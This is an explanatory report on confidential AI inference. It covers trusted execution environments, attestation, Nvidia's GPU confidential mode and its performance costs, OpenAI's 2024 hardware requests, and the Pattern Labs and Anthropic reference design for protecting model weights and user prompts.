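# Frontier developers' published designs for confidential model inference

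## What does confidential inference protect, and how does trusted hardware do it?

Confidential inference means running an AI model so that whoever operates the machine cannot read the model's weights, the user's data, or both. Inference is the use of a trained model to answer prompts. Large models mostly run on servers in data centres, and the operator of an ordinary server can read anything the machine is processing. Confidential inference relies on processors and AI chips that isolate part of a computer from its operator and can prove to a remote party which program is running there.

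OpenAI argued for such protections in a May 2024 post about the security of AI data centres. Anthropic published a white paper on the subject in June 2025 with Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular. Apple, Meta and Google have since deployed related systems, and OpenAI began its own pilot in November 2026.

### Why ordinary encryption stops short

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, "stored in a file or series of files" (OpenAI, *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, 2024). The largest models have from hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025). The weights are the product of the algorithms, data and computing time that went into training, and a thief who copies them can run the model without paying for any of that.

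OpenAI argued that nearly all the usefulness of model weights comes from being online, on servers that answer requests from the public, so the weights have to be stored where attackers can try to reach them. Many other valuable secrets can be kept offline. A certificate authority, which vouches for the identity of websites, can keep its master key in guarded hardware with no network connection, and owners of cryptocurrency keep "cold wallets" off the internet.

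*Confidential Computing Primer*, which the AI developer Cohere wrote for customers of its confidential service, distinguishes data at rest, in transit and in use. Disk encryption protects data at rest, and TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, protects data in transit. Neither protects data in use, which sit in memory in readable form while a program works on them. The operating system and the hypervisor (the program that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones) can read that memory, and so can anyone with administrator rights over either.

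With ordinary encryption, a model's weights and inputs must be decrypted before the processor can compute with them. Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers *x*, multiplies it by a matrix of weights *W*, and applies a simple function *f*, roughly *y* = *f*(*Wx*). In the first layer *x* comes from the prompt, and each later layer starts from the output of the one before. Encryption makes *W* and *x* look like random noise, and multiplying the encrypted values gives a result from which no one could recover *Wx*.

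Confidential inference also needs to protect the intermediate results that the server stores while a model writes an answer. The server keeps them in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for every new word. *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper that presents an open-source system for confidential inference, cites research showing that these results are enough to reconstruct a user's prompt.

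Homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, is still far too slow to replace trusted hardware. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports taking 25.3 seconds on eight Nvidia H100 chips just to process a 128-token prompt (a token is a word or part of one) with Llama-3-8B, a model of only 8 billion parameters. Homomorphic encryption can also leave the model's weights unprotected. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Themis, a system for the same model that keeps the prompt encrypted throughout, but the server holds the weights unencrypted.

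### Three parties, two aims

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe inference as a transaction between three parties. The model owner is usually the company that trained the model, but sometimes one that adapted an existing model with its own data. It wants to hide the weights and the architecture, meaning the order and layout of the operations that use the weights. The data owner is the user, who wants to hide the prompts and the answers. The service provider runs the machines. It has no secrets of its own to protect in the transaction, but wants to be able to assure the other two parties that it cannot access theirs.

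One company often fills two of these roles. A developer that serves its own model from its own data centre is both model owner and service provider. Hiding the weights from the service provider then means hiding them from the developer's own staff, and from an intruder who has taken over their accounts. When a developer offers its model through a cloud platform such as Amazon Bedrock, all three parties are separate and each has reason to be wary of the other two.

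Out of this come two aims, a confidential model and confidential data, and a system can meet either one without the other.

One variant of the Pattern Labs and Anthropic design protects the model, but not the user's prompts, from the service provider. The user sends a prompt over TLS to the provider, which decrypts it and passes it to the protected part of the machine. The weights are readable only inside that part, so the provider cannot copy the model.

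By contrast, the prototype in *OpenPcc* runs Llama-3 8B, whose weights Meta has published, so the model doesn't need to be kept secret. The user's software encrypts the prompt so that only the protected machine can decrypt it, and the operator handles only ciphertext.

A confidential model lets a developer place its weights in someone else's cloud, or on a customer's own premises, without handing over a usable copy. National security is another motive. A 2024 report by the research organisation RAND defines five levels of protection for weights. Irregular notes that the report strongly recommends confidential computing for the top two, which are meant for models dangerous enough that states might try to steal them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that, at those levels, an owner may even want to keep the weights out of its own reach from the start of training. Confidential data matters to a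 hospital or a bank that wants to use an outside model on records it may not show to outsiders.

Protecting weights also takes different engineering from protecting prompts. Weights are one enormous file, which the owner can encrypt well in advance and the machine loads when it starts. Prompts are small and arrive all day from people who have never connected to the machine before.

### What a trusted execution environment is

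Both aims depend on a trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, which is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the operating system, the hypervisor and the operator. Weights and prompts may exist unencrypted only inside the TEE's perimeter, called the confidential boundary. Pattern Labs and Anthropic define a TEE by three properties.

The first is isolated memory. No software outside the TEE can read what is inside, not even the core of the operating system (the kernel), which can read everything on a normal machine. Commonly, the processor encrypts data before sending them to the memory chips, using a key that it generates and never reveals to software. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) points out that the hypervisor still manages memory and disks, but now handles ciphertext. It can still see which parts of memory the program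 touches, and when.

This isolation has to come from the hardware, because an administrator who can install kernel software to shield a program can also install software that removes the shield.

The second property is disabled debugging. Programmers can normally pause a running program at a breakpoint, trace its instructions, or read counters that record the processor's activity. A hostile operator could use these tools to get around the memory encryption, so the TEE switches them off. But if a careless implementation lets an operator start the enclave in a debug mode and still decrypts the weights in that mode, an attacker can probably decrypt them outside the TEE as well.

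Attestation completes the definition: the hardware can produce a signed statement of which code the TEE is running.

AI chips complicate all three, because the heavy arithmetic happens on a graphics processor (GPU) or similar accelerator, a separate device with its own memory, so the boundary has to extend across its connection to the main processor. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), on recent Nvidia hardware the GPU starts up in a confidential state, encryption protects that connection, and a remote party checks a signed report from each chip.

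### One attestation, step by step

Attestation lets someone who has never seen a machine decide whether to trust it with a secret. It goes like this:

1. As the TEE starts, the machine computes a cryptographic hash of each piece of software before running it. A hash is a short fingerprint, and changing one character of the code changes the fingerprint completely. The hardware folds each new fingerprint into a running total by the rule *m*<sub>new</sub> = *H*(*m*<sub>old</sub> ‖ *H*(code)), where *H* is the hash function and ‖ means "joined to". Software can add to this total but cannot set it to a value of its choice. The final value is the measurement.
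2. The program inside the TEE generates a fresh pair of keys. The private key never leaves the protected memory.
3. The hardware puts the measurement and the public key into one document and signs it. The signing key is traceable, through a chain of certificates, to the manufacturer of the chip.
4. The remote party checks the signature and the chain. It also compares the measurement with the value it expects for the program it is willing to trust.
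5. If everything matches, the remote party encrypts its secret with the public key from the document and sends it. Only the program that holds the private key can open it.

The document must contain the public key as well as the measurement. If it contained only the measurement, a dishonest operator could start a genuine enclave, forward its document, and then give the remote party the operator's own key, which would let the operator read the secret. Because the signature covers both the key and the measurement, replacing the key makes the signature invalid. The client in *OpenPcc* therefore checks the signature, the claims about the machine and the key before it encrypts anything.

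When the aim is to keep data confidential, the user's own software does the checking. Cohere states that its client refuses the connection if the environment is not genuine or runs unexpected code. To keep the model's weights confidential, developers typically leave the check to a key management system, which holds the key to the encrypted weights and releases it only to an enclave with the right measurement.

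Attestation establishes which code is running, but not whether that code is harmless. In an example from Gloria Z, someone who wants to run an AI agent privately puts it in an Amazon Nitro Enclave (Amazon's version of a TEE) and confirms by attestation that the machine is running exactly the intended software. But the agent relies on Anthropic's Claude, which it calls over the internet, so every prompt leaves the enclave and Anthropic can read it, even though nothing has malfunctioned. A measurement is useful only to someone who knows what the measured code does, and a user who cannot inspect that code has to trust whoever wrote it.

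### Small enclaves and confidential virtual machines

TEEs differ in how much software they protect. Intel's older technology, SGX, protects a single application and leaves the operating system outside the protected area. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a confidential virtual machine, which is a virtual computer with its own operating system.

Small enclaves and confidential virtual machines differ in their trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. For a small enclave, that is mainly the chip and one program. A confidential virtual machine adds an operating system kernel, drivers and background services, and a bug in any of these might let an attacker in. Pattern Labs and Anthropic raise this objection to treating an entire virtual machine as the TEE, and note that a leaner one would avoid it.

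Practical needs, however, favor confidential virtual machines. The early enclaves had little memory and required specially written software. A confidential virtual machine has no such fixed memory limit and can use several terabytes, according to *OTRO* (2026), a paper on private handling of prompts inside TEEs. That is the right order of magnitude for frontier models, since a trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes. Standard inference programs are also written for a normal operating system, which a confidential virtual machine can run, and an accelerator attached to the virtual machine falls inside the boundary without special arrangements. OpenPcc and Cohere both use confidential virtual machines. Cohere also restricts what can happen inside them with a read-only file system and a policy on which programs may run.

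The chip stays in the trusted computing base either way, and sources differ on how well it resists an attacker with physical access to the server. *OTRO* lists physical attacks among those a TEE protects against. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes TEEs as designed to stop software attacks, and not designed to be secure against physical ones. The survey's view is the safer assumption. Encrypted memory defeats the simplest physical attack, reading out the memory chips, but even Cohere, which has a product to sell, lists physical attacks among the remaining risks.

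### The published designs by date

Developers have published calls for technology that did not yet exist at the necessary scale, sketches of systems, and descriptions of services that people use.

- May 2024: OpenAI's post on secure infrastructure is a call for research and investment. It sets out three properties that AI chips should have.
- June 2024: Apple's Private Cloud Compute is a running product, which takes on the Apple Intelligence tasks that are too demanding for the user's own device. The forum post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* gives the date.
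- June 2025: The white paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic is a reference design. It does not state that Anthropic runs such a system, and *OpenPcc* remarks on the lack of an implementation that others could deploy.
- 2025: Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp is a running product.
- 2025: Google's Private AI Compute is a running product. Gloria Z counts it, with Apple's and WhatsApp's, among the designs in production.
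- August 2026: Private Safety Processing, which OpenAI previewed in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), was then in tests with early customers. It is a system for detecting misuse without showing customers' content to staff, and so a companion to confidential inference, not an instance of it.
- November 2026: OpenAI's Private Inference is a pilot with a small group of business customers. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, reports that OpenAI lists it as an alpha, an early test version, and has given no date for general release.
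- Undated: Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted is a product, and the company's documentation explains how customers deploy and verify it.

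## What did OpenAI ask of AI accelerators in 2024, and what can the chips do now?

On 3 May 2024 OpenAI published *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, which listed six security measures. The first was trusted computing for AI accelerators. The other five were isolation between networks and between cloud customers, operational and physical security for data centres, audit standards specific to AI, AI for cyber defence, and resilience through redundancy and continued research.

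OpenAI argued for new hardware on the grounds that weights, unlike root certificates or cold wallets, have to stay online to be useful. The owner of an offline root key can split it into shares that several people must combine to rebuild it, but the weights behind ChatGPT have to be available all day to serve requests. They also have to be in research clusters, where staff train new models, so OpenAI counted those clusters and the staff's login credentials as targets too.

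A small security chip can keep a private key reasonably safe online, signing messages with the key without revealing it. But OpenAI noted that such chips can perform only a limited set of operations. Signing is a small calculation with a small key, while a large language model multiplies its inputs by billions of weights for every token. So the chip that protects the weights while they are in use must also do the model's arithmetic.

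### What a thief would still lack

OpenAI hoped that hardware protection would give AI accelerators three properties. Each one leaves a thief short of something different.

One of OpenAI's requests in 2024 was that an outside party be able to check cryptographically that a GPU is authentic and unmodified. Otherwise, an intruder who controls the host could present a software imitation of a GPU, or a real one with altered firmware, and wait for the owner to send the model weights. The check requires a signature that only genuine hardware can produce, which the intruder would lack.

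OpenAI also wanted weights to stay encrypted until the machine loads them onto the GPU. A thief who copied the disks would then get ciphertext without the key. So would an intruder who had taken over the host's operating system and main memory, because only ciphertext passes through them.

The last property was a unique cryptographic identity for each GPU, so that an owner could encrypt weights for particular chips. A thief who stole the encrypted weights couldn't decrypt them by buying GPUs of the same type. Those GPUs would pass a test of authenticity but wouldn't hold the private keys of the chosen chips. OpenAI also wanted users' devices to encrypt prompts for the GPUs that serve the request, so that every server on the way would handle only ciphertext.

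OpenAI called confidential computing for GPUs "nascent" and wrote that success was "far from given". It said both hardware and software needed investment before the technology could offer the scale and speed that many large models require. It also noted that the CPU versions had had several vulnerabilities and warned against expecting the GPU versions to be flawless.

The post also lists properties without giving a design. It doesn't specify what program loads the weights, what service holds the keys, or who must inspect the code. Those gaps matter because a genuine GPU runs the programs it receives. If an intruder can submit a program that copies the decrypted weights back to the host, the GPU's authenticity doesn't help the owner.

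OpenAI returned to the subject in May 2025, in a security paper for OpenAI for Countries, its programme for building AI infrastructure with governments abroad. The problem is harder there because the machines are in another country. The paper links to the 2024 post and adds organisational controls to the technical idea. OpenAI promises that nobody will gain access without its direct approval, backed by monitoring and auditing. It also plans reviews before deployment, because some advanced models may be too risky for certain sites.

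### Nvidia's confidential mode and its need for a second enclave

Nvidia introduced confidential computing with its Hopper generation of GPUs, which includes the H100. Early access began in July 2023 and general access in February 2024, according to the version history in Nvidia's white paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). OpenAI was therefore accurate in describing the technology as "just hitting the market".

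Nvidia has delivered attestation more fully than the other two properties. The company fuses a private signing key into each GPU at the factory and never exposes it to software, firmware or the host, according to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* (July 2026). At start-up, the GPU runs only firmware signed by Nvidia. Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service then compares the GPU's signed report and the CPU enclave's measurements against known good values. This normally happens once, when the workload starts, so it adds no delay to individual requests.

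Outsiders can verify the signature, but they can see much less of how the GPU produces the report. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of the system, had to rely partly on Nvidia's patents to work out which engine inside the GPU does this. An owner who accepts the result is trusting Nvidia as chip maker and firmware signer, and also as verifier if the owner uses Nvidia's service.

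The H100 can't provide confidential inference alone. A GPU takes its orders from a driver on the main processor, and the inference server that receives prompts and schedules work runs there as well. On an ordinary operating system, the operator could read all of it. Nvidia therefore requires a confidential virtual machine on the CPU, using Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV, and recommends the stronger SEV-SNP for AMD chips. The weights reach the GPU like this:

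1. The driver inside the confidential virtual machine and the GPU agree on a shared secret, from which they derive session keys.
2. A remote service checks the reports from both CPU and GPU and releases the model's decryption key into the virtual machine.
3. Software in the virtual machine decrypts the weights. The driver encrypts them again with a session key and places the ciphertext in a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary memory that the GPU can reach.
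4. The GPU fetches the ciphertext and decrypts it into its own protected memory.

The bounce buffer is needed because the processor blocks outside devices from the virtual machine's private memory. The host can read the buffer, but the data in it is encrypted.

This falls a little short of what OpenAI described. The weights are readable inside the CPU's enclave before they reach the GPU, so a thief who breaks the CPU's protection doesn't need to attack the GPU, and OpenAI had worried about flaws in CPU enclaves, among other things. The per-chip identity is also narrower than OpenAI's version, because the key that Nvidia fuses into the GPU signs reports but doesn't decrypt weights. A model owner who wants only certain GPUs to run a model has to put that rule into the service that releases the decryption key. A user's prompt likewise goes to the virtual machine, which passes it to the GPU encrypted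 with a session key.

A newer standard, TDISP, would remove the need for the bounce buffer by letting a confidential virtual machine admit a device such as a GPU into its boundary and exchange data with it directly over an encrypted link. Both the CPU and the GPU must support TDISP, and any switch between them must pass the encrypted traffic through. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* notes that the necessary hardware and driver support was not yet shipping for its June 2026 test system.

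The H100's memory is unencrypted, whereas Intel's and AMD's CPU enclaves encrypt theirs, as Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confidential LLM Inference*. This weakness matters mainly against someone with physical access to the chip. The researchers, most of them at ETH Zurich, concluded that CPU enclaves without any GPU were the better choice for small models with the strictest security needs. They write that Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, adds memory encryption, but they could not test it because no cloud company offered those chips in confidential mode at the time.

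### Models that need many GPUs

A frontier model doesn't fit on one GPU. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, has 183 gigabytes of usable memory. A model with a trillion weights would need eleven B200s at two bytes per weight, or six at one byte, before counting the memory for users' conversations. The GPUs have to exchange intermediate results constantly, and anyone who can read that traffic can learn about the prompts. The confidential boundary therefore has to cover the links between chips as well as the chips.

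Nvidia's Hopper generation protected traffic between GPUs poorly. NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs, had no encryption on the H100, and Chrapek and colleagues wrote that secure traffic between the chips had to go through the host instead. Nvidia later released Protected PCIe, a mode for confidential work on Hopper servers with eight GPUs. It protects PCIe, the connection between the processor and the GPUs.

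Blackwell servers encrypt NVLink traffic among up to eight B200 or B300 GPUs. The newest generation, Rubin, extends the boundary to a whole rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, which Nvidia describes as a single security domain of 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the connections between them. By the same arithmetic as before, that is ample room for a model with trillions of weights. Nvidia promises "near-unencrypted performance" at this scale, but the performance post it cites for details covers a B300 server, not a full rack.

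In October 2026 Nvidia also introduced Confidential Bare Metal, in which a model developer rents an entire physical server, controls all its software, and keeps the infrastructure provider outside the trust boundary. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that Nvidia extended confidential computing to its 72-GPU Grace Blackwell racks at the same time, and that Google Cloud was adding support on its machines of that type. Confidential Bare Metal suits a developer that wants to protect weights in someone else's data centre. It does less for a user who wants to hide prompts from that developer, since the developer controls the server's software.

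Protection gets harder again when a model spans several servers. Large services normally let the network card read and write GPU memory directly, so data can skip the CPU. Nvidia's confidential mode blocked this on the Blackwell system tested in June 2026, so data had to travel from GPU to CPU, across the network, and from CPU to GPU. For H100 instances, Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 gigabytes per second, compared with 40 without confidential mode. Many operators also process prompts on one group of machines and generate the answers on another, which requires moving the KV cache between them quickly. The Blackwell paper calls this a harder integration problem in confidential mode but gives no figure for the overhead.

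### Chips from Google, Amazon and OpenAI

Nvidia's rivals have published far less. Chrapek and colleagues wrote in 2025 that Nvidia's GPU enclave was the only accelerator enclave entering the market on a large scale. VentureBeat presents AMD's Helios racks as an open-standards alternative to Nvidia's encrypted Rubin racks.

The gap matters most for developers that run their models on several kinds of chip. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a survey by elsiejang1 of which accelerators support the technology, finds that Google's TPUs did not yet support it. The survey lists Amazon's Trainium among the chips that Anthropic uses. It argues that a model's weights are only as secure as the least secure chip and data centre that hold them. That is right for theft, because a thief needs only one copy, so encrypting Nvidia racks does little for weights that also sit unprotected on another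 company's accelerator.

Some protection is possible even without a confidential mode on the accelerator. Google's Private AI Compute runs on TPUs, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a way to connect an accelerator without native support to an enclave on the CPU. In such arrangements, though, security depends more on the surrounding system and less on the accelerator.

OpenAI has now developed its own inference accelerator, Jalapeño, with the chip company Broadcom, and planned to deploy the first ones by the end of 2026. The announcement focuses on how quickly the two companies designed the chip and on the prospect of cheaper computing. It remains unclear whether Jalapeño has the three properties that OpenAI asked of the industry in 2024. OpenAI evidently still wants them. In a job advert for a hardware security architect, it mentions aligning new hardware with its "trusted computing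 and cryptographic requirements". TechRadar reports that OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, called for secure execution paths in CPUs and accelerators, along with kill switches in AI clusters.

### What the protection costs

OpenAI worried in 2024 about speed as well as security. Early measurements on single GPUs were encouraging. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, found that the H100's confidential mode added less than 7% overhead for most queries and almost none for larger models and longer texts. With a small model, Chrapek and colleagues measured a throughput loss of roughly 4 to 8%, which shrank as they enlarged the batches and inputs. A prototype from Stanford added less than 1% to the response time of a 32-billion-parameter model on long inputs. These results suggest that the extra work lies mostly in moving data to the GPU and starting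 jobs there, so it takes a smaller share of the time when each job is bigger.

Newer tests cover several GPUs at once. In the table below, the H100 figures come from Chrapek and colleagues, who used the inference program vLLM on a rented Azure machine. The B200 figures come from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, and the B300 figures from Nvidia's July 2026 post. The B200 and B300 tests were both run with SGLang, another inference program.

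| Hardware | Model | Load | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 H100 NVL | Llama2 7B | range of batch and input sizes | 4.4–7.5% |
| 1 B200, standard software | Qwen3-8B | 16–64 simultaneous requests | 34–39% |
| 1 B200, patched software | Qwen2.5-72B | 1–32 simultaneous requests | under 1% |
| 4 B200s, patched software | MiniMax-M2.7 (229B) | 32 requests, 2,048-token answers | 1.5% |
| 8 B200s, patched software | MiniMax-M2.7 (229B) | 32 requests, 2,048-token answers | 2.8–3.6% |
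| 8 B200s, patched software | MiniMax-M2.7 (229B) | 32 requests, 256-token answers | 14.4% |
| HGX B300 server, patched software | Qwen3.5-397B | 4–256 simultaneous requests | 1.0–7.5% |

The spread on a single B200, from nothing measurable to more than a third, is down to software. To produce each token, the processor sends the GPU a series of commands, and in confidential mode it has to encrypt every one. The Blackwell paper puts the extra cost at about 12 microseconds per command, which gives a simple rule:

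added time per step ≈ number of commands × 12 µs

The paper's test of this rule used the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B under vLLM, which sends about 185 commands per step. The rule predicts about 2.2 milliseconds of extra time per step. With eight requests in the batch, the measured increase was 2.28 milliseconds, from 4.51 to 6.79, which cut throughput by a third. The extra time stays the same however many requests share the step, so larger batches spread it over more requests. A better remedy is to record the whole series of commands once and replay it with a single command, which Nvidia calls CUDA graphs. In the paper's synthetic test, this reduced the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times.

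SGLang had a different problem. Normally the server copies each new token back from the GPU while the GPU is already working on the next. Confidential mode forces the GPU to wait for the copy, and with 64 simultaneous requests its utilisation fell from 74% to 57%. The patches hand the copying to a separate worker so the GPU can keep working. Nvidia's B300 test also relied on patches to SGLang and a related library. An operator that installs a standard release may lose much more performance than the headline figures suggest.

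With several GPUs, NVLink encryption adds overhead that better software cannot remove. On B200s it takes about 10 to 18% of the bandwidth between chips, and small transfers take about four times as long to arrive. The effect on users depends on how the operator divides the model. In tensor parallelism, each layer's matrices are spread over several GPUs, which have to combine their results at every layer. When attention (the part of each layer that relates tokens to one another) was split over two GPUs in this way, the performance loss for MiniMax-M2.7 rose from 9.0% with 4,000-token inputs to 14.5% with 32,000. Qwen3.5-397B ran on eight GPUs without splitting attention, so each GPU handled attention for its own requests, and the loss fell from 11.1% to 1.9% over the same range.

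Encryption also slows the GPUs less when answers are long. The same eight GPUs lost 14.4% with short answers and about 3% with long ones. They exchange the most data while they process the prompt and much less for each token of the answer, so a long answer spreads the overhead from the prompt over more tokens. Encryption would therefore slow a service that reads documents and returns brief labels more than a chatbot that writes essays.

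These results come mostly from companies with an interest in the outcome. The Blackwell paper is the work of a firm called Confidential.ai, and its summary figure of "about 1-3%" applies to well-chosen settings. Nvidia advertises up to 98% of normal performance, but in its own table only two of the fourteen combinations of load and input length lost 2% or less. Tinfoil (2026), a vendor of confidential computing, is more open about the bad cases. It found that the delay between tokens on Blackwell grew by about 1% with an inference program adapted to confidential mode and by about 30% with an unadapted one under heavy load. With few simultaneous requests, the delay more than doubled. The vendors' figures broadly agree that a well-tuned service loses a few per cent of its performance. The Blackwell paper assumed that the hardware was secure and measured only the loss of performance.

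Confidential mode also slows model loading. In one of the Blackwell paper's tests, data moved from the processor to the GPU at 3.5 gigabytes per second in confidential mode and 51.6 without it. Another of its tests reached about 10 in confidential mode. At those rates, filling one B200's memory takes between 18 and 52 seconds instead of about four. The delay hardly matters for a server that loads one model and runs it for days, but it matters more for an operator that keeps switching models on the same GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites a study by Martinez Ibarra and colleagues, who found that model swaps were faster without confidential mode.

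Confidential computing slows training more than inference, because GPUs exchange far more data in training. The Blackwell paper measured a slowdown of 10 to 13% on eight B200s in its recommended settings, and Tinfoil reports 18 to 32%. OpenAI's 2024 argument covered research clusters as well as public services, and protecting weights still slows work on research clusters considerably more.

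## How does the Anthropic and Pattern Labs design load a model and answer a request?

OpenAI's 2024 post did not specify which program should load the weights or how that program should get the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic address both questions in their June 2025 white paper, and they describe its core as "a sketch, or reference design".

The white paper gives principles and doesn't say that Anthropic runs this system. Its examples are other organisations' products and prototypes, such as Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, Google's Confidential Space and Nvidia's H100. Irregular announced the paper as the outcome of a research collaboration and mentioned no deployment. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* lists it as a design paper, separately from the services that NEAR AI Cloud, Tinfoil and other providers already run. In a December 2025 forum post, *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*,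 an outsider guessed that Anthropic was probably building such a service and put the chance that both Anthropic and OpenAI would launch one by mid-2027 at about 70%.

### Three components

The design has three components. The confidential inference service takes in encrypted weights and prompts, runs the model and returns the answers. Model provisioning prepares a finished model for the service by encrypting its weights and architecture. The enclave development and build environment produces the program that runs inside the enclave and the measurement others use to recognise it.

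The inference service answers users' requests, while the other two components do their work beforehand. A mistake in either of those two can still defeat the system's protections later. For example, an intruder in the build environment could add a few lines of code that leak the weights, and the hardware would measure the tampered program and sign the measurement just as it would for a clean one.

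The Pattern Labs and Anthropic design covers a model's secrecy only during inference. Before provisioning, the weights normally exist unencrypted wherever the developer trained them, and a forgotten backup from that stage would make the enclave pointless. The white paper mentions two remedies for the most dangerous models. The developer can harden its training servers and destroy the unencrypted copy as soon as the encrypted one exists, although someone could still steal the weights before then. Or it can train the model inside a TEE, so that no readable copy ever exists outside one. The white paper leaves the design of such training to others.

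### Two programs called "loader"

Pattern Labs and Anthropic use the word "loader" for two different programs, one on each side of the confidential boundary.

The host loader runs on the ordinary part of the machine and belongs to the service provider. It starts the enclave, checks that it is valid, and carries messages in and out. The enclave has no network connection of its own, only a tunnel to the host, so it depends on the host loader and a few companion programs to reach the user, the key management system (KMS), and the storage that holds the encrypted weights.

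A corrupt host loader can therefore cut off the enclave, refuse to start it, or skip the check and start a different program in its place. Because the KMS and the user's software can't trust the host loader, each has to examine an attestation document itself.

The model loader runs inside the enclave, where it decrypts the weights, loads the model and runs it on each prompt. Since the loader can read both the weights and the prompts, the model owner and the user both have to trust it. The white paper requires the loader to do nothing with weights or prompts that inference doesn't strictly require. Above all, it must not send decrypted weights out through the tunnel. Isolated memory doesn't prevent that, because the tunnel has to stay open for the model's answers.

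The model loader must also contain no secrets. The enclave image, the package of files from which the enclave starts, is normally unencrypted, so anyone who has it can take the loader apart and find any key hidden in it. The model's architecture is also secret, so the developer can't write it into the loader. The loader has to read it from the encrypted files, along with the weights.

The remaining program is general-purpose, so one model loader can serve many models, much as a video player can show any film in a format it knows. When the owner brings out a new model, they only have to encrypt the new files. The loader's measurement stays the same, so nobody needs to review the program again, and the KMS can keep releasing keys to that measurement.

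Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that a well-designed enclave program might not need frequent changes. That may be optimistic for a frontier developer, since a new architecture can require new accelerator code. The developer could add this code to the model loader, which changes the measurement, or ship it inside the encrypted files, where the loader's reviewers can't see it.

In the reference design in Nvidia's *Architecture Summary*, the model provider sends the platform operator an encrypted image and the encrypted model files. The program inside the image can be vLLM, another standard inference server or a custom one. The model's key arrives separately, from a service that releases it only after attestation.

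### From stored weights to a running model

Suppose a developer wants to run a model with a trillion weights, about two terabytes of data, in another company's cloud. The design in *Confidential Inference Systems* works like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and architecture with a data key. It then encrypts the data key with a second key, which stays in the KMS. This is envelope encryption.
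2. The developer uploads the encrypted files to cloud storage. The storage can have weaker protection than the enclave, because nobody can read the files without the data key.
3. The developer sets the KMS's policy so that only an enclave with the approved measurement can obtain the data key.
4. The host loader starts the enclave, and the hardware measures the image.
5. The host loader copies the encrypted weights into the enclave through the tunnel.
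6. The model loader generates a fresh pair of keys and opens a TLS connection to the KMS, again through the tunnel. It sends an attestation document that contains its public key, followed by the encrypted data key.
7. The KMS checks the document against its policy. It decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the enclave's public key, and sends it back.
8. The model loader recovers the data key with its private key, decrypts the weights and architecture, and loads the model.

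With envelope encryption, the KMS doesn't have to handle the weights. Let *W* be the weights, *d* the data key, *k* the key in the KMS and *p* the enclave's public key, and let *E*<sub>x</sub>(*y*) mean "*y* encrypted with *x*". Cloud storage holds *E*<sub>d</sub>(*W*) and *E*<sub>k</sub>(*d*) together. The KMS only has to convert *E*<sub>k</sub>(*d*) to *E*<sub>p</sub>(*d*), so it processes a few dozen bytes instead of two terabytes. The key *k* never leaves the KMS, and *d* is readable only there and inside the enclave.

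The host loader handles only ciphertext throughout the sequence, apart from the image and the attestation document, which are not secret. The model's size and the timing of the enclave's key requests are still visible to it.

Because every connection passes through the host, an intruder who controls it can also pose as the server at the far end of the tunnel and send malformed replies to try to trigger a bug in the enclave's network software. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call interception of the TLS connection "potentially devastating", and give the connection between the enclave and KMS as an example. Because of step 7, an intruder who only listened would still find the data key encrypted for the enclave, but one who could also alter messages would have more ways to attack.

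### How a prompt gets in and out

The model is now ready for use. When the system has to hide prompts from the service provider, the sequence continues:

9. The user's software receives an attestation document from the enclave, checks it, and takes the enclave's public key from it.
10. The software encrypts the prompt so that only the enclave can decrypt it. The host passes the ciphertext into the tunnel.
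11. The model loader decrypts the prompt, runs the model and encrypts the answer for the user.
12. The host carries the encrypted answer back.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic also allow a simpler path for systems that protect only the model. The service provider decrypts the prompt on the host and passes it to the enclave unencrypted, and the answer returns the same way. Encrypting the prompt again between the host and the enclave would not hide it from the provider, which can already read it.

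On the simpler path, the provider can read the user's data but the model owner can't. This may suit a user who already trusts a cloud company and wants to use another company's model there. It doesn't benefit the user when a developer serves its own model from its own machines, because the provider and the model owner are then the same company.

The simpler path makes it easier to look for misuse because the provider can screen prompts with ordinary software outside the enclave. With end-to-end encryption, screening has to happen inside a protected boundary. According to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, Meta does this for WhatsApp by running a second model in a separate TEE to check message summaries.

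Users who want end-to-end encryption can also have a KMS verify the enclave's attestation document. Their software encrypts the prompt through a KMS whose policy allows only the right enclave to decrypt it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point to an Amazon sample project for Nitro Enclaves that does this. The approach would suit a company that already keeps its keys in a KMS, but the company would then depend on the KMS to verify attestation documents correctly.

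The white paper requires that a model owner be able to confirm which program receives the weights and trace what the program does with them, but it makes the same ability optional for users. A user without it can still know that the operator can't see inside the enclave, but must take the model owner's word that the model loader doesn't save or forward the prompt.

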